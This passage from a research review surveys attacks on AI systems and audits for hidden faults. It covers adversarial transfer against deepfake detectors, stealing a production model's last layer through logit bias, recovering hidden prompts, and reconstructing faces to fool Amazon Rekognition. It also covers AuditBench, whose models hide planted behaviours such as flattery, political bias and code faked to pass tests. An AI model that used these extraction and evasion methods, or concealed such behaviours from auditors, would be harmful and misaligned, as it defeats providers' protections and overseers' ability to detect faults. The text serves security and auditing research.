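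It might also help explain why support poisoning transferred so badly, since Oldewage and colleagues tailored their pixel changes to one classifier's adaptation step. But they also used only one surrogate, so their result doesn't separate the two possible causes.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

Even when the place, the objective and the outcome are the same, transfer varies greatly from one pair of models to another. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, September 2026) provides the most systematic evidence. A deepfake detector classifies a picture of a face as real or manipulated, and the attacker wants a manipulated picture to pass as real.

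The researchers trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of three choices:

- **Encoder architecture:** three convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and three transformers.
- **Pretraining:** ordinary photographs from ImageNet, or face recognition.
- **Deepfakes in the training data:** swapped faces, re-enacted faces, fully synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four.

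They altered 2,000 fake pictures to fool each of 60 detectors, changing every pixel by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and tested the results on the other 59. This gave 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs of detectors for each of two attacks. The first was a version of AutoAttack, a standard combination of several methods. The second, CW-EOT, optimises the picture under small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise, much as other attacks use random crops. Both attacks fooled the detector they were built on more than 99% of the time.

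To find out what predicts transfer, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that shared one characteristic with pairs that didn't, holding the other relevant characteristics fixed. The table shows how many percentage points sharing each characteristic added to the success rate.

| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder architecture | 22 | 13 |
| Pretraining | 9 | 21 |
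| Type of deepfake in the training data | 3 | 19 |
| Only the broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 4 | 7 |

All eight effects were statistically significant. Their order depends on the attack, so there is no single measure of how good a surrogate is. AutoAttack transferred best between detectors with the same architecture, while CW-EOT transfer depended more on the data the detectors were trained on. The researchers suggest that the two attacks exploit different kinds of similarity, though they did not measure gradients or latent vectors. They found no evidence that any group of detectors consistently made better surrogates than another.

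Attacks transferred better between these detectors when they started from the same pretrained model, even though fine-tuning changed all their weights. This is worrying for anyone who builds a private classifier on a public encoder.

### Why the averages looked safe

Across all surrogates, AutoAttack succeeded on an average of 7% of pictures and CW-EOT on 20%. Mamede and colleagues then checked, for each picture, whether a perturbation from any surrogate in a given pool fooled the target.

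| How success is counted | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over surrogates | 7% | 20% | – |
| Any other detector works | 92% | 90% | 96% |
| Any works, excluding those with the target's architecture or all its training deepfakes | 30% | 63% | 64% |

Averaging success rates across surrogates hides weaknesses in the target because it mixes a few good surrogates with many poor ones and ignores that different surrogates succeed on different pictures. If each of ten surrogates fools the target on a different tenth of the pictures, the average success rate is 10%, but every picture has a perturbation that works. The average is also 10% if all ten succeed on the same tenth, but then none of them works on the other pictures.

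The 64% is an upper bound for this collection of attacks. Even the restricted pool contained 30 or 40 surrogates, depending on the target, and two attacks on each gave 60 or 80 versions of every picture. An attacker who can see the detector's answers could keep trying, but one with a single attempt would have to guess which version to send and could expect a result closer to the average.

The restricted pool also kept surrogates with the same kind of pretraining as the target, and shared pretraining was one of the best predictors of transfer. A company that pretrains its own encoder on private data might therefore resist transferred attacks better than 64% suggests. The study doesn't show how much better, because it never excluded those surrogates from the pool.

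Many of the detectors were poor at recognising deepfakes unlike those they had trained on, although the success rates count only fakes that the target had caught before the attack. Mamede and colleagues trained each detector once, so they could not tell how much of the variation came from the random seed. Pixel attacks transferred well between the ten ResNet18 classifiers, which differed only in their seeds. This suggests that seeds matter less than architecture or data, but those attacks were universal and involved a different task.

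### Predicting transfer before an attack

An auditor would like to know in advance whether a surrogate resembles the target closely enough for an attack to transfer. In *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict this without running an attack.

They passed the same images through two encoders and compressed the surrogate's latent vectors into a low-dimensional map with an algorithm called UMAP, which keeps similar vectors close together. Next they placed the target's vectors on the same map. They measured the mismatch by the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from a point in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other:

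H(S, T) = max{ max over s of min over t of ‖s − t‖, max over t of min over s of ‖s − t‖ }

Here s and t are points in the surrogate's set S and the target's set T. After rescaling, the distance ranges from 0, when the two sets coincide, to 1, when they overlap as little as possible. For one pair of encoders the distance was 0.09 on synthetic scenes, 0.12 on pictures of clothing and 0.22 on aerial photographs, so similarity depends on the kind of image as well as the models.

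Across the pairs of models tested, attacks transferred more successfully between more similar models, with a correlation of 0.56. A linear relationship of that strength leaves about two-thirds of the variation in transfer success unexplained. The test covered only small image networks and one simple attack that takes a single gradient step.

The proof about rotated networks suggests that the method might predict an attack will fail to transfer when it would transfer perfectly. Two networks that compute the same function in different coordinates would share every pixel attack, but the second network's vectors could fall in the wrong place on the first one's map. CKA would avoid this problem.

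Dale and colleagues' method needs the target's latent vectors, as CKA and cosine similarity do, so it is a grey-box method in the terms used by Casper and colleagues. Dale and colleagues describe it as suitable for black-box models because it needs no weights or gradients. Someone outside a commercial model could follow the deepfake study and choose surrogates with a similar architecture and training history, but companies often keep those secret too. The best option for an outsider is probably to use a varied set of surrogates and count the inputs that at least one of them can break.

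### An experiment to separate the explanations

The largest remaining uncertainty is whether O-Attack transfers well because of what it optimises or because misdescription is easy to cause. Researchers could separate these explanations with an experiment that varies only the objective and the outcome, keeping the photographs, surrogates and pixel limit the same. They could use a harmless rule, such as an instruction never to mention colours, instead of a jailbreak. To apply the encoder objective to rule-breaking, they could match the latent vectors of a picture that already leads the surrogate to break the rule.

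| What the attacker optimises | Outcome | Transfer if the objective decides | Transfer if the outcome decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's latent vectors | Misdescription | High | High |
| Surrogate's written answer | Misdescription | Low | High |
| Encoder's latent vectors | Rule-breaking | High | Low |
| Surrogate's written answer | Rule-breaking | Low | Low |

O-Attack belongs in the first row, and the image jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues belong roughly in the last. The two explanations lead to the same prediction for each of these rows, so comparing the two studies cannot show which explanation is right, though results from the middle rows could.

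The experiment should start with open models, where researchers can measure how far each altered picture's latent vector lies from those of ordinary photographs. If transfer falls as that distance grows, that would support the explanation based on connectors. Researchers would need several training runs of each surrogate and a baseline with unaltered pictures, and should report the success of the whole set of surrogates alongside the average. They could then test the same pictures on closed models to see whether the pattern holds where nobody outside the company can measure the latent space.

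## How much of a closed latent space can be reconstructed from outside

The measures of encoder similarity described so far all require both models' latent vectors, which companies rarely release. But a model computes its answers from those vectors, so the answers carry information about them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) gave the most precise demonstration in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, where they extracted the last layer of two of OpenAI's models for less than $20.

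### What logits reveal about the last layer

A language model's final step is a matrix multiplication. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a final hidden state h, a latent vector whose number of coordinates is the model's width. The last layer is a matrix W with one row per token, and it turns this vector into logits:

z = W h

Language models have many more tokens than hidden dimensions. The first LLaMA models had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and between 4,096 and 8,192 hidden dimensions, and GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The logits can therefore vary in only as many independent ways as h has dimensions.

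Suppose a model has two hidden dimensions and four tokens, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The table shows its logits for three prompts. An outsider sees only the last four columns.

| | Hidden state | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prompt B | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Prompt C | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

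In every column, C equals twice A minus B. Any further prompt would also give a combination of A and B, so the logits have rank 2, and the outsider can conclude that the model is two dimensions wide.

For a real model, the outsider collects the logits for slightly more prompts than the suspected width, puts them in the columns of a matrix Q, and computes its singular value decomposition:

Q = U Σ Vᵀ

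The singular values in Σ measure how much the logits vary in each independent direction. In the example they are 6.7, 5.5 and 0. In practice, rounding errors make the last values tiny instead of zero, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the largest relative drop from one value to the next. On six open models, this gave the width to within one dimension, except for GPT-2 Small. The method gave 757 for that model, which is nominally 768 wide but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

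The same decomposition recovers the last layer up to an unknown linear transformation G:

U Σ = W G

In the example, the outsider could use the logits of prompts A and B as coordinates. The four tokens' rows would then be (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (1, −2). This preserves some relations, such as the third row being the sum of the first two, but it doesn't preserve angles. The first two rows are at right angles in W and 45 degrees apart in the reconstruction.

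Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can recover W exactly from a standard transformer's logits, however many queries they make, because a model storing the same information in other coordinates could give identical answers. In theory an outsider could narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, but the researchers had no efficient way to do so.

### Getting logits from a commercial interface

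No commercial interface that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned full logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens. That was enough. The attacker adds a large bias B to token i, which pushes it into the top five, and compares its log-probability yᵢ with that of the token R that was originally the most likely:

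zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

For prompt A in the example, token 3 is the most likely. Adding a bias of 10 to token 2 raises its log-probability to 8 above token 3's. Without the bias, the difference is 8 − 10 = −2, which matches their logits, 1 and 3, in the table. Each query compares four tokens with R, and the attacker needs only slightly more tokens than the model's width rather than the whole vocabulary.

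The attack also works without log-probabilities. The attacker raises a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias needed equals the gap between its logit and the top token's. The best version of this search takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities are available.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues inferred the widths of five models that were available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish two of them. The researchers extracted the full last layer only from ada and babbage and estimated the cost of doing so for the others.

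| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Withholding the GPT-3.5 widths had limited value because another team independently found the same weakness and published an estimated width of about 4,600 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

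The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights, such as 0.4% (8,192 × 32,000) in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, but they considered the attack important because it was the first to extract precise information about a deployed transformer.

### What the interfaces return now

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers do not describe the changes in detail, but say they resemble the defences proposed in the paper. One of these is to stop customers from combining logit bias with log-probabilities, because the combination makes the attack about ten times cheaper. A provider could also disguise a model's width by adding dimensions of random noise. The researchers made GPT-2 Small appear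 1,024 wide this way.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for an older programming interface, still listed both log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens and biases from −100 to 100. Support varies by model, according to the page. Log-probabilities require a model to run without reasoning, and OpenAI lists GPT-6.1 Terra among the models that can.

Support for log-probabilities has been patchy. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer got up to five alternatives per token from GPT-5.1, but got server errors from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 when requesting more than one. Another developer later requested 20 from GPT-5.4 without an error. Google withdrew support more deliberately. Developers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests for log-probabilities from two Gemini 3 previews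 had worked until that day, then failed with a message saying the models did not support them. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface returns no log-probabilities.

The last-layer attack is therefore probably impractical against most leading models today, though the documentation alone is not enough to confirm this for OpenAI's models. If a model still accepts a logit bias, an attacker could use the search that needs no log-probabilities, but the number of logits needed grows with the square of the model's width. For a hypothetical model with a width of 10,000, the attack would require about 100 million logits and 370 million queries, and the provider would have a good chance of noticing that many queries.

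### From log-probabilities to hidden states

Log-probabilities also reveal how the model has encoded a particular prompt. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, proved that they determine the final hidden state up to a linear transformation. The proof is short. Subtracting the log-probability of a reference token removes the normalising term, and what remains depends linearly on h:

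log pᵢ − log p_ref = zᵢ − z_ref = (wᵢ − w_ref) · h

Here wᵢ is token i's row of W. If an outsider does this for as many tokens as h has dimensions, the results form a vector A h, where the matrix A is unknown but the same for every prompt. If A is invertible, this vector contains all the information in h.

In the four-token example, with token 4 as the reference and tokens 1 and 2 as the others, the hidden states (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1) become (1, 0), (3, 5) and (−1, −5). The coordinates change, but the third vector is still twice the first minus the second.

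An outsider needs only one more log-probability than the model has dimensions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that would be about 4,600 log-probabilities instead of one for each of the 100,277 tokens in its vocabulary. In practice, Nazir and colleagues added about 100 randomly chosen tokens, because some tokens have nearly redundant rows in W and would make A lose information.

### Recovering hidden prompts

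Nazir and colleagues used these vectors to recover prompts the attacker could not see, such as the instructions a company puts in front of a customer's question. They ran an open model on 2 million known prompts and recorded its recovered hidden states over the first 16 tokens of each answer. They trained a second, smaller language model, called an inverter, to reconstruct the prompt from these states. Several tokens are better than one because the model may not use some details of the prompt until later in its answer.

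The table shows how often the inverter reproduced a prompt word for word when given the states for 32 tokens. The earlier figures are for Llama 2 Chat, which has 7 billion parameters, while the Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion.

| Hidden prompts | Best earlier method | Llama 2 Chat | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions similar to the training data | 23% | 45% | 33% |
| Coding requests | 17% | 57% | 22% |
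| Questions to an assistant | 7% | 10% | 5% |

Training the inverter on 32 tokens and giving it 64 raised the Llama 2 Chat results to 51%, 60% and 13%. The researchers suggest that the Llama 3.1 figures may be lower because of its more thorough safety training, but this is hard to tell from only two chat models.

Simply asking a model to repeat its prompt sometimes works better than using the inverter. The base version of Llama 2, which has not been trained to chat, tends to repeat its prompt, and the best of several requests recovered 62% of the coding prompts exactly, compared with 48% for the inverter. None of these requests recovered any prompt exactly from Llama 2 Chat.

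All these tests used open models, whose log-probabilities are freely available. Training an inverter the same way for a closed model as wide as GPT-3.5 Turbo would require about 150 billion log-probabilities. Nazir and colleagues also propose a way to adapt an existing inverter to a new model without further training, which would remove the need for most of these. The attacker would still need log-probabilities for answers to the hidden prompt, and people using a finished product usually see only text.

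### Translating embeddings from an unknown encoder

Some services do return latent vectors. A text encoder made for search turns a passage into a single vector, called an embedding, and companies store these in large databases. Someone who steals such a database might not know which encoder produced it, but *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) showed that keeping the encoder unknown offers limited protection. Its method, vec2vec, translates embeddings from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one. It needs no access to the unknown encoder and no texts encoded by both.

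The attacker trains a translator F₁ from the unknown space to the known one and another, F₂, in the opposite direction. Both pass through a shared latent space. A network R₁ maps embeddings into the shared space and back to where they started. The training minimises four losses:

- **Adversarial loss.** Separate networks learn to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translators learn to fool them. The same contest takes place in the shared space.
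- **Reconstruction loss,** ‖R₁(x) − x‖². Passing through the shared space should not lose information.
- **Cycle-consistency loss,** ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖². Translating an embedding there and back should return the original.
- **Vector-space preservation.** The similarities between pairs of translated embeddings should be consistent with those in the space they arrive in.

The adversarial loss alone would not be enough, because a translator could produce a realistic set of embeddings while turning every text about football into one about tax. In one test, translation matched 91% of texts correctly, but it matched none after Jha and colleagues removed any one of the cycle-consistency loss, the preservation loss or the adversarial training in the shared space.

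The training used a million short passages per encoder, drawn from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. The researchers tested translations by comparing them with the known encoder's embeddings of the same text. They report cosine similarities as high as 0.96, although the highest in their main results is 0.92. They also checked whether the right embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates. The table shows four of the translations.

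| Translation | Similarity, Wikipedia | Matched, Wikipedia | Similarity, medical records | Matched, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stella to GTE | 0.92 | 100% | 0.91 | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 0.74 | 60% |
| GTE to Granite | 0.75 | 95% | 0.73 | 9% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0.82 | 1% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because Stella and GTE are both built on the language model BERT, and their embeddings match perfectly without translation. When two encoders are built on different language models, their untranslated embeddings match about as often as random guesses would. For these pairs, vec2vec matched 95% of the Wikipedia texts on average but only 21% of the medical records.

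The last row shows that the similarity figures can be misleading. Similarity hardly changed between the two kinds of text, while matching fell from 84% to 1%. Another method in the same comparison reached a similarity of 0.83 on the Wikipedia texts without matching any of them. E5 probably gives most texts fairly similar embeddings, so even a wrong answer scores well.

A translated embedding can reveal information about a text without identifying the exact text. Jha and colleagues used a tool that turns embeddings back into text, and extracted some information from up to 80% of 50 corporate emails, depending on the pair of encoders. A language model judged what counted as information. The reconstructed texts were often garbled, but some contained names and dates.

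The method is also unstable, and the researchers had to train it several times and keep the best result. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced it with a simpler procedure that runs on an ordinary processor and needs about 60,000 embeddings instead of 2 million. It assumes that the two spaces differ mainly by a rotation:

1. Group the embeddings in each space into clusters, which should correspond roughly to topics.
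2. Compute how similar the clusters in each space are to one another, and pair up the clusters so that the two patterns agree. If two topics are close together in one space and far from a third, their partners should be too.
3. Describe each embedding by its similarity to every cluster, and use these descriptions to find approximate counterparts in the other space.
4. Compute the rotation that best maps the embeddings onto their counterparts.
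5. Apply the rotation, find better counterparts, and repeat.

Dar reports that this matches or exceeds vec2vec. Separately trained encoders can therefore arrange texts in nearly the same way and differ mostly in their choice of axes.

### Do models converge on one representation?

Both methods rely on a 2024 conjecture called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In Dar's summary, it holds that well-trained models converge on a shared geometry because that geometry reflects the structure of the data. The similarity between two sentences should then depend on their meaning and hardly at all on the encoder. Jha and colleagues make the stronger conjecture that networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data converge closely enough for someone to learn to translate between their representations without paired examples.

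There are several reasons to doubt that the strong version holds generally enough to cover commercial models. If it did, hiding the latent space would conceal little more than a choice of coordinates.

The encoders in these tests are not very independent. Three of the five main ones started from BERT, and all five are of similar size and were trained on large collections of ordinary text. Some of the agreement between them may come from their shared origins and similar training data rather than from language itself.

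The medical records are a more serious problem. If the geometry came from meaning alone, a translator trained on Wikipedia should work nearly as well on hospital notes. Jha and colleagues reasonably point out that their translations still preserved some information about diseases absent from the training data. But the matching was poor, perhaps because the encoders agree on broad topics and disagree on finer distinctions, such as those between thousands of similar notes.

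Agreement also falls when the training objective changes. CLIP learned to match captions with pictures, and translations between it and the text encoders matched 0% to 72% of texts. The strong hypothesis allows this because it covers only models with the same objective, but a closed model's objective may also be unknown.

The hypothesis seems to describe well how similar models arrange common material. This often allows an attacker to identify the subject of a document, but much less often the exact document.

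### Locating a stored face from similarity scores

A single number per query can also expose a latent vector, if the number measures closeness to that vector. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, demonstrated this on face verification, which resembles few-shot classification with one labelled example. The system encodes a person's enrolled photograph as a unit vector y, which it stores. It also encodes each new photograph presented to it and returns a score based on the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

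The attacker submits photographs of other faces, whose vectors x₁, x₂ and so on are known from an open surrogate encoder. Each score gives one equation:

sᵢ = xᵢ · y + εᵢ

The error εᵢ reflects the difference between the surrogate and the real encoder. In a two-dimensional space with no error, if photographs at (1, 0) and (0, 1) scored 0.6 and 0.8, the stored vector would be (0.6, 0.8). The attacker then uses an inverse network, trained on the surrogate, to turn the estimated vector into an image of a face, and submits the image.

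An earlier attack of this kind needed only 100 queries but rarely succeeded when the system demanded a very high score. Kim and colleagues identified three sources of error and reduced each of them:

- **The two encoders differ.** The attacker measures how the target system scores the probe photographs against one another, and uses these scores to correct for the distortion between the two spaces.
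- **A hundred photographs cover only part of the space.** The attacker chooses them to lie along the 100 directions in which faces vary most.
- **The inverse network is imprecise.** The researchers built a better one.

They tested the attack in March 2026 on version 7 of Amazon's Rekognition service, using the score threshold of 99 that Amazon recommends for law enforcement. On three collections of photographs, the reconstructed faces passed as the enrolled person 93% to 97% of the time, compared with at most 0.6% for the earlier method. The attack was limited to 100 queries per person, apparently not counting the queries for the correction. The correction compares 100 probe photographs with one another, which makes 4,950 pairs, but the attacker has to do this only once per system.

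The images often look nothing like the victim, because the attack recovers the position the encoder gives the face, and a very different-looking picture can have the same position. The researchers submitted the images digitally, so they did not have to fool a camera.

Kim and colleagues' tests on open systems show how much the attack depends on shared geometry. With a threshold that lets through one false match in a million, the attack succeeded 33% of the time on a system whose architecture, training data and training objective all differed from the surrogate's, and 85% to 89% of the time on two systems more similar to the surrogate. Its success rate fell to 0.13% on an encoder trained with a method that makes its geometry less like that of open models. This result counts against the strong version of the hypothesis, because it suggests that a developer can avoid convergence on purpose.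 Training an encoder this way may also be a better defence than hiding the scores, since employees with access to the scores could still carry out the attack.

### The same calculation for a prototype classifier

Similar algebra applies to the prototype classifiers described at the start, if the operator uses a public encoder and returns probabilities. With squared Euclidean distance, the log-probabilities of two classes A and B differ by

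log p(A) − log p(B) = ‖v − c_B‖² − ‖v − c_A‖² = 2v · (c_A − c_B) + constant

The ‖v‖² term cancels, so the difference is linear in the latent vector v. An outsider who knows v for each input can solve for the direction c_A − c_B and the constant with d + 1 queries, where d is the dimension of the latent space.

With prototypes at (2, 2) and (7, 2), inputs at (4, 2), (5, 2) and (4, 3) give differences of 5, −5 and 5. Moving one unit to the right lowers the difference by 10, and moving up changes nothing, so the boundary is the vertical line at 4.5. The outsider has reconstructed the classifier's decision rule for these two classes from three answers, though not the prototypes themselves. For the 1,600-dimensional encoder in the first photograph example, the same reconstruction would take 1,601 well-chosen queries, and more if the probabilities were rounded.

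### Whether attackers can use what they recover

Most of this work uses the recovered geometry to read private material, such as prompts (Nazir and colleagues) and parts of documents (Jha and colleagues). Of these studies, only the one on faces used a reconstructed latent vector to make the target system give a wrong answer. Its target was a specialised encoder whose score directly measures distance in latent space, unlike a chatbot's text.

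Carlini and colleagues left attacks based on the stolen layer to future work. The layer alone doesn't help much with altering an input, because it provides ∇ᵥL, the direction in which the final hidden state should move, but no information about the Jacobian J, which depends on all the layers below.

A stolen last layer might also help indirectly, by revealing where a model came from. Carlini and colleagues checked their results by solving for the matrix G that best aligned the stolen layer with the real one. Anyone with a stolen layer could align it in the same way with the last layers of open models that use the same vocabulary. A nearly perfect fit would suggest that the closed model is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the open one, which would give an attacker a close surrogate and an auditor evidence of the model's origins. Carlini and colleagues did not test this.

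### The middle layers

The methods that recover the last layer go no further because they rely on logits being a linear function of the final hidden state. The steps below it are non-linear, so the logits have no simple rank that would reveal those steps' weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer. Researchers have reconstructed whole networks from their outputs, but only small ones with a simple design. Those methods measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, which is impossible when the input is made of whole tokens. Models that accept images remove that obstacle, but attention, rounding and the number of weights remain obstacles.

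Even a complete reconstruction would not reveal the model's internal coordinates, for the same reason as with the last layer. Only someone who can write directly to the activations would need those coordinates. For input-space attacks, the reconstruction would be a perfect surrogate.

Two studies from 2026 start from hidden states that an attacker already has, so they do not show that the middle layers leak information. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, searched for the tokens that would reproduce GPT-2's last-layer states and recovered 97.5% of ten-token texts exactly. The search required the model's weights and a separate state for every token. An outsider to a closed model has neither, which is why Nazir and colleagues had to train an inverter.

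In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) studied hidden states from the middle of ten open models. Given one such state, an attacker tries to identify which of a large set of candidate texts produced it. The obvious defence is to add random noise to the state before releasing it. Bell tested 1,536 noise designs, and none kept the states both moderately useful and moderately private against an attacker who knew the design. One design almost completely defeated the attacker but reduced the states' usefulness too much.

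This result matters more for audits than for outside attacks. A provider that lets auditors read activations from real conversations is in effect giving them the conversations. Auditors can avoid this by using only their own test prompts, but then they would not see how the model handles real users' requests.

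## Whether testing from outside finds hidden faults

Nobody knows how many hidden faults a commercial model has, so nobody can measure what share of them an audit finds. Researchers instead plant faults in open models and count how many an auditor discovers. Their experiments bear on the dispute between Casper and colleagues, who expect outside tests to miss backdoors and other rare failures, and Cen and Alur, who think black-box access is enough for many audits.

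### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Earlier experiments of this kind used only a handful of models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released 56 in *AuditBench* (February 2026). They later found an error in some of the training data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. The figures below are the corrected ones.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional model called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, show up in ordinary answers. Others appear only with certain topics or users. One model favours Russia's interests, but only in policy discussions. Another gives purely positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. A third, faced with an impossible programming problem, writes code that returns the expected test results and presents it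 as a solution.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had behaved this way.

Many of the models then admitted their behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers used an automated interrogator to extract confessions and a language model to rewrite the replies without them. They trained half of the models on the rewritten replies alone and the other half with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which also penalises the original confessions. The models trained with KTO confessed less. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

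### The investigator and its tools

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours. A run counted as a success if a language model judged any of the ten correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model in each of 13 configurations (chat alone, and chat plus one of 12 tools).

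Seven of the tools work from outside:

- Prefilling lets the agent write the start of the target's answer, which the target then has to continue.
- User-turn sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own answer.
- Raw text completion makes the target continue a plain text with no chat formatting.
- Scaffolded versions of these three use a helper model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and return all the results.
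- Petri, an open-source auditing program, holds test conversations in advance, and the agent reads summaries of the 50 most suspicious.

The other five require access to activations. Two of them are steering vectors, which push the activations towards honesty or confession while the target answers. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features with readable labels. The logit lens applies the model's last layer to activations from an earlier one, to see which tokens the model would predict from them. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words.

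| Added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded raw text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user-turn sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the inside tools matched the three scaffolded outside tools. The inside tools helped most on models trained on documents without KTO, where their success rate averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations without KTO, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on the KTO models.

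The success of raw text completion depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. It found 87% of behaviours in the document-trained models without KTO and 83% in those with it. The overall average of 58% implies that it found only about 31% in the conversation-trained models. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce such documents when it continues plain text, but a fault that arose another way may leave nothing similar to reproduce.

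The conversation-trained models with KTO were the hardest targets. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on these models, and none did better by more than 2.1 points.

### From a tool's output to the right conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also measured, without using the agent, how often the tools' outputs contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that scored well did not help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

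One reason is that the agent neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it. With this plain version, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed.

Tools could also distract the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Petri's summaries helped the agent detect a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong, raising its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But with a model that withheld information to protect animals, the summaries lowered the agent's successes from 60 runs to 37, because the agent spent its time on Petri's suggestions instead of exploring.

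Sometimes the agent had the evidence and misread it. For the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Petri described another model's rising enthusiasm quite accurately, but the agent reported sycophancy.

A low score for an inside tool therefore depends on the agent's ability as well as the tool's quality. A stronger agent might do better with the same readings, and the researchers expect scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. But a stronger agent would presumably also do better with chat, so it is hard to guess which tools would gain most.

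The tools' success varied between models. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. The sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 and the activation oracle to 14, but scaffolded prefilling and text completion each reached 15. For the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, none of the tools that read the model's internals helped. Scaffolded user-turn sampling found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because when the model was made to write as the user, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

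### What the result means for closed models

AuditBench supports Cen and Alur less strongly than it first appears to, because the three best outside tools need control over how the conversation reaches the model. Many public interfaces format the chat themselves and do not let customers request raw text completion, write the start of an answer, or have the model speak as the user. A customer using one of these interfaces would be closer to the agent with chat alone, at 35.5%.

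AuditBench did not test scaffolding on ordinary chat, so it is unclear how much of the improvement an outsider could get just by sending more varied questions. Offering these three options would be an easy first step for a developer who wants to help auditors without exposing activations.

The experiment also compared tools one at a time, whereas an auditor with access to activations would still have the outside tools. *How to train your model organism* (2026) makes this point about such evaluations in general. AuditBench therefore ranks tools but does not measure how much inside access would add for an auditor who already had the best outside tools. It includes no clean models, so it cannot show how often an agent would suspect a harmless one. In a real audit, someone would also have to work out which of the ten guesses was right.

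A further problem is that the researchers planted the faults on purpose. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small, fairly readable part of a model's internal vectors, so planted faults are probably easier to find than faults that emerge gradually from ordinary training. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

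The success of outside tests also seems to depend on how readily a model reveals its faults. In *How to train your model organism*, how often models stated their planted bias correlated strongly (0.79) with the success of black-box audits. *Pando* (2026) varied whether models explained their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. Black-box prompting matched or beat every inside method only when the explanations were truthful. This supports Casper and colleagues, since audits most need to detect models that mislead their auditors.

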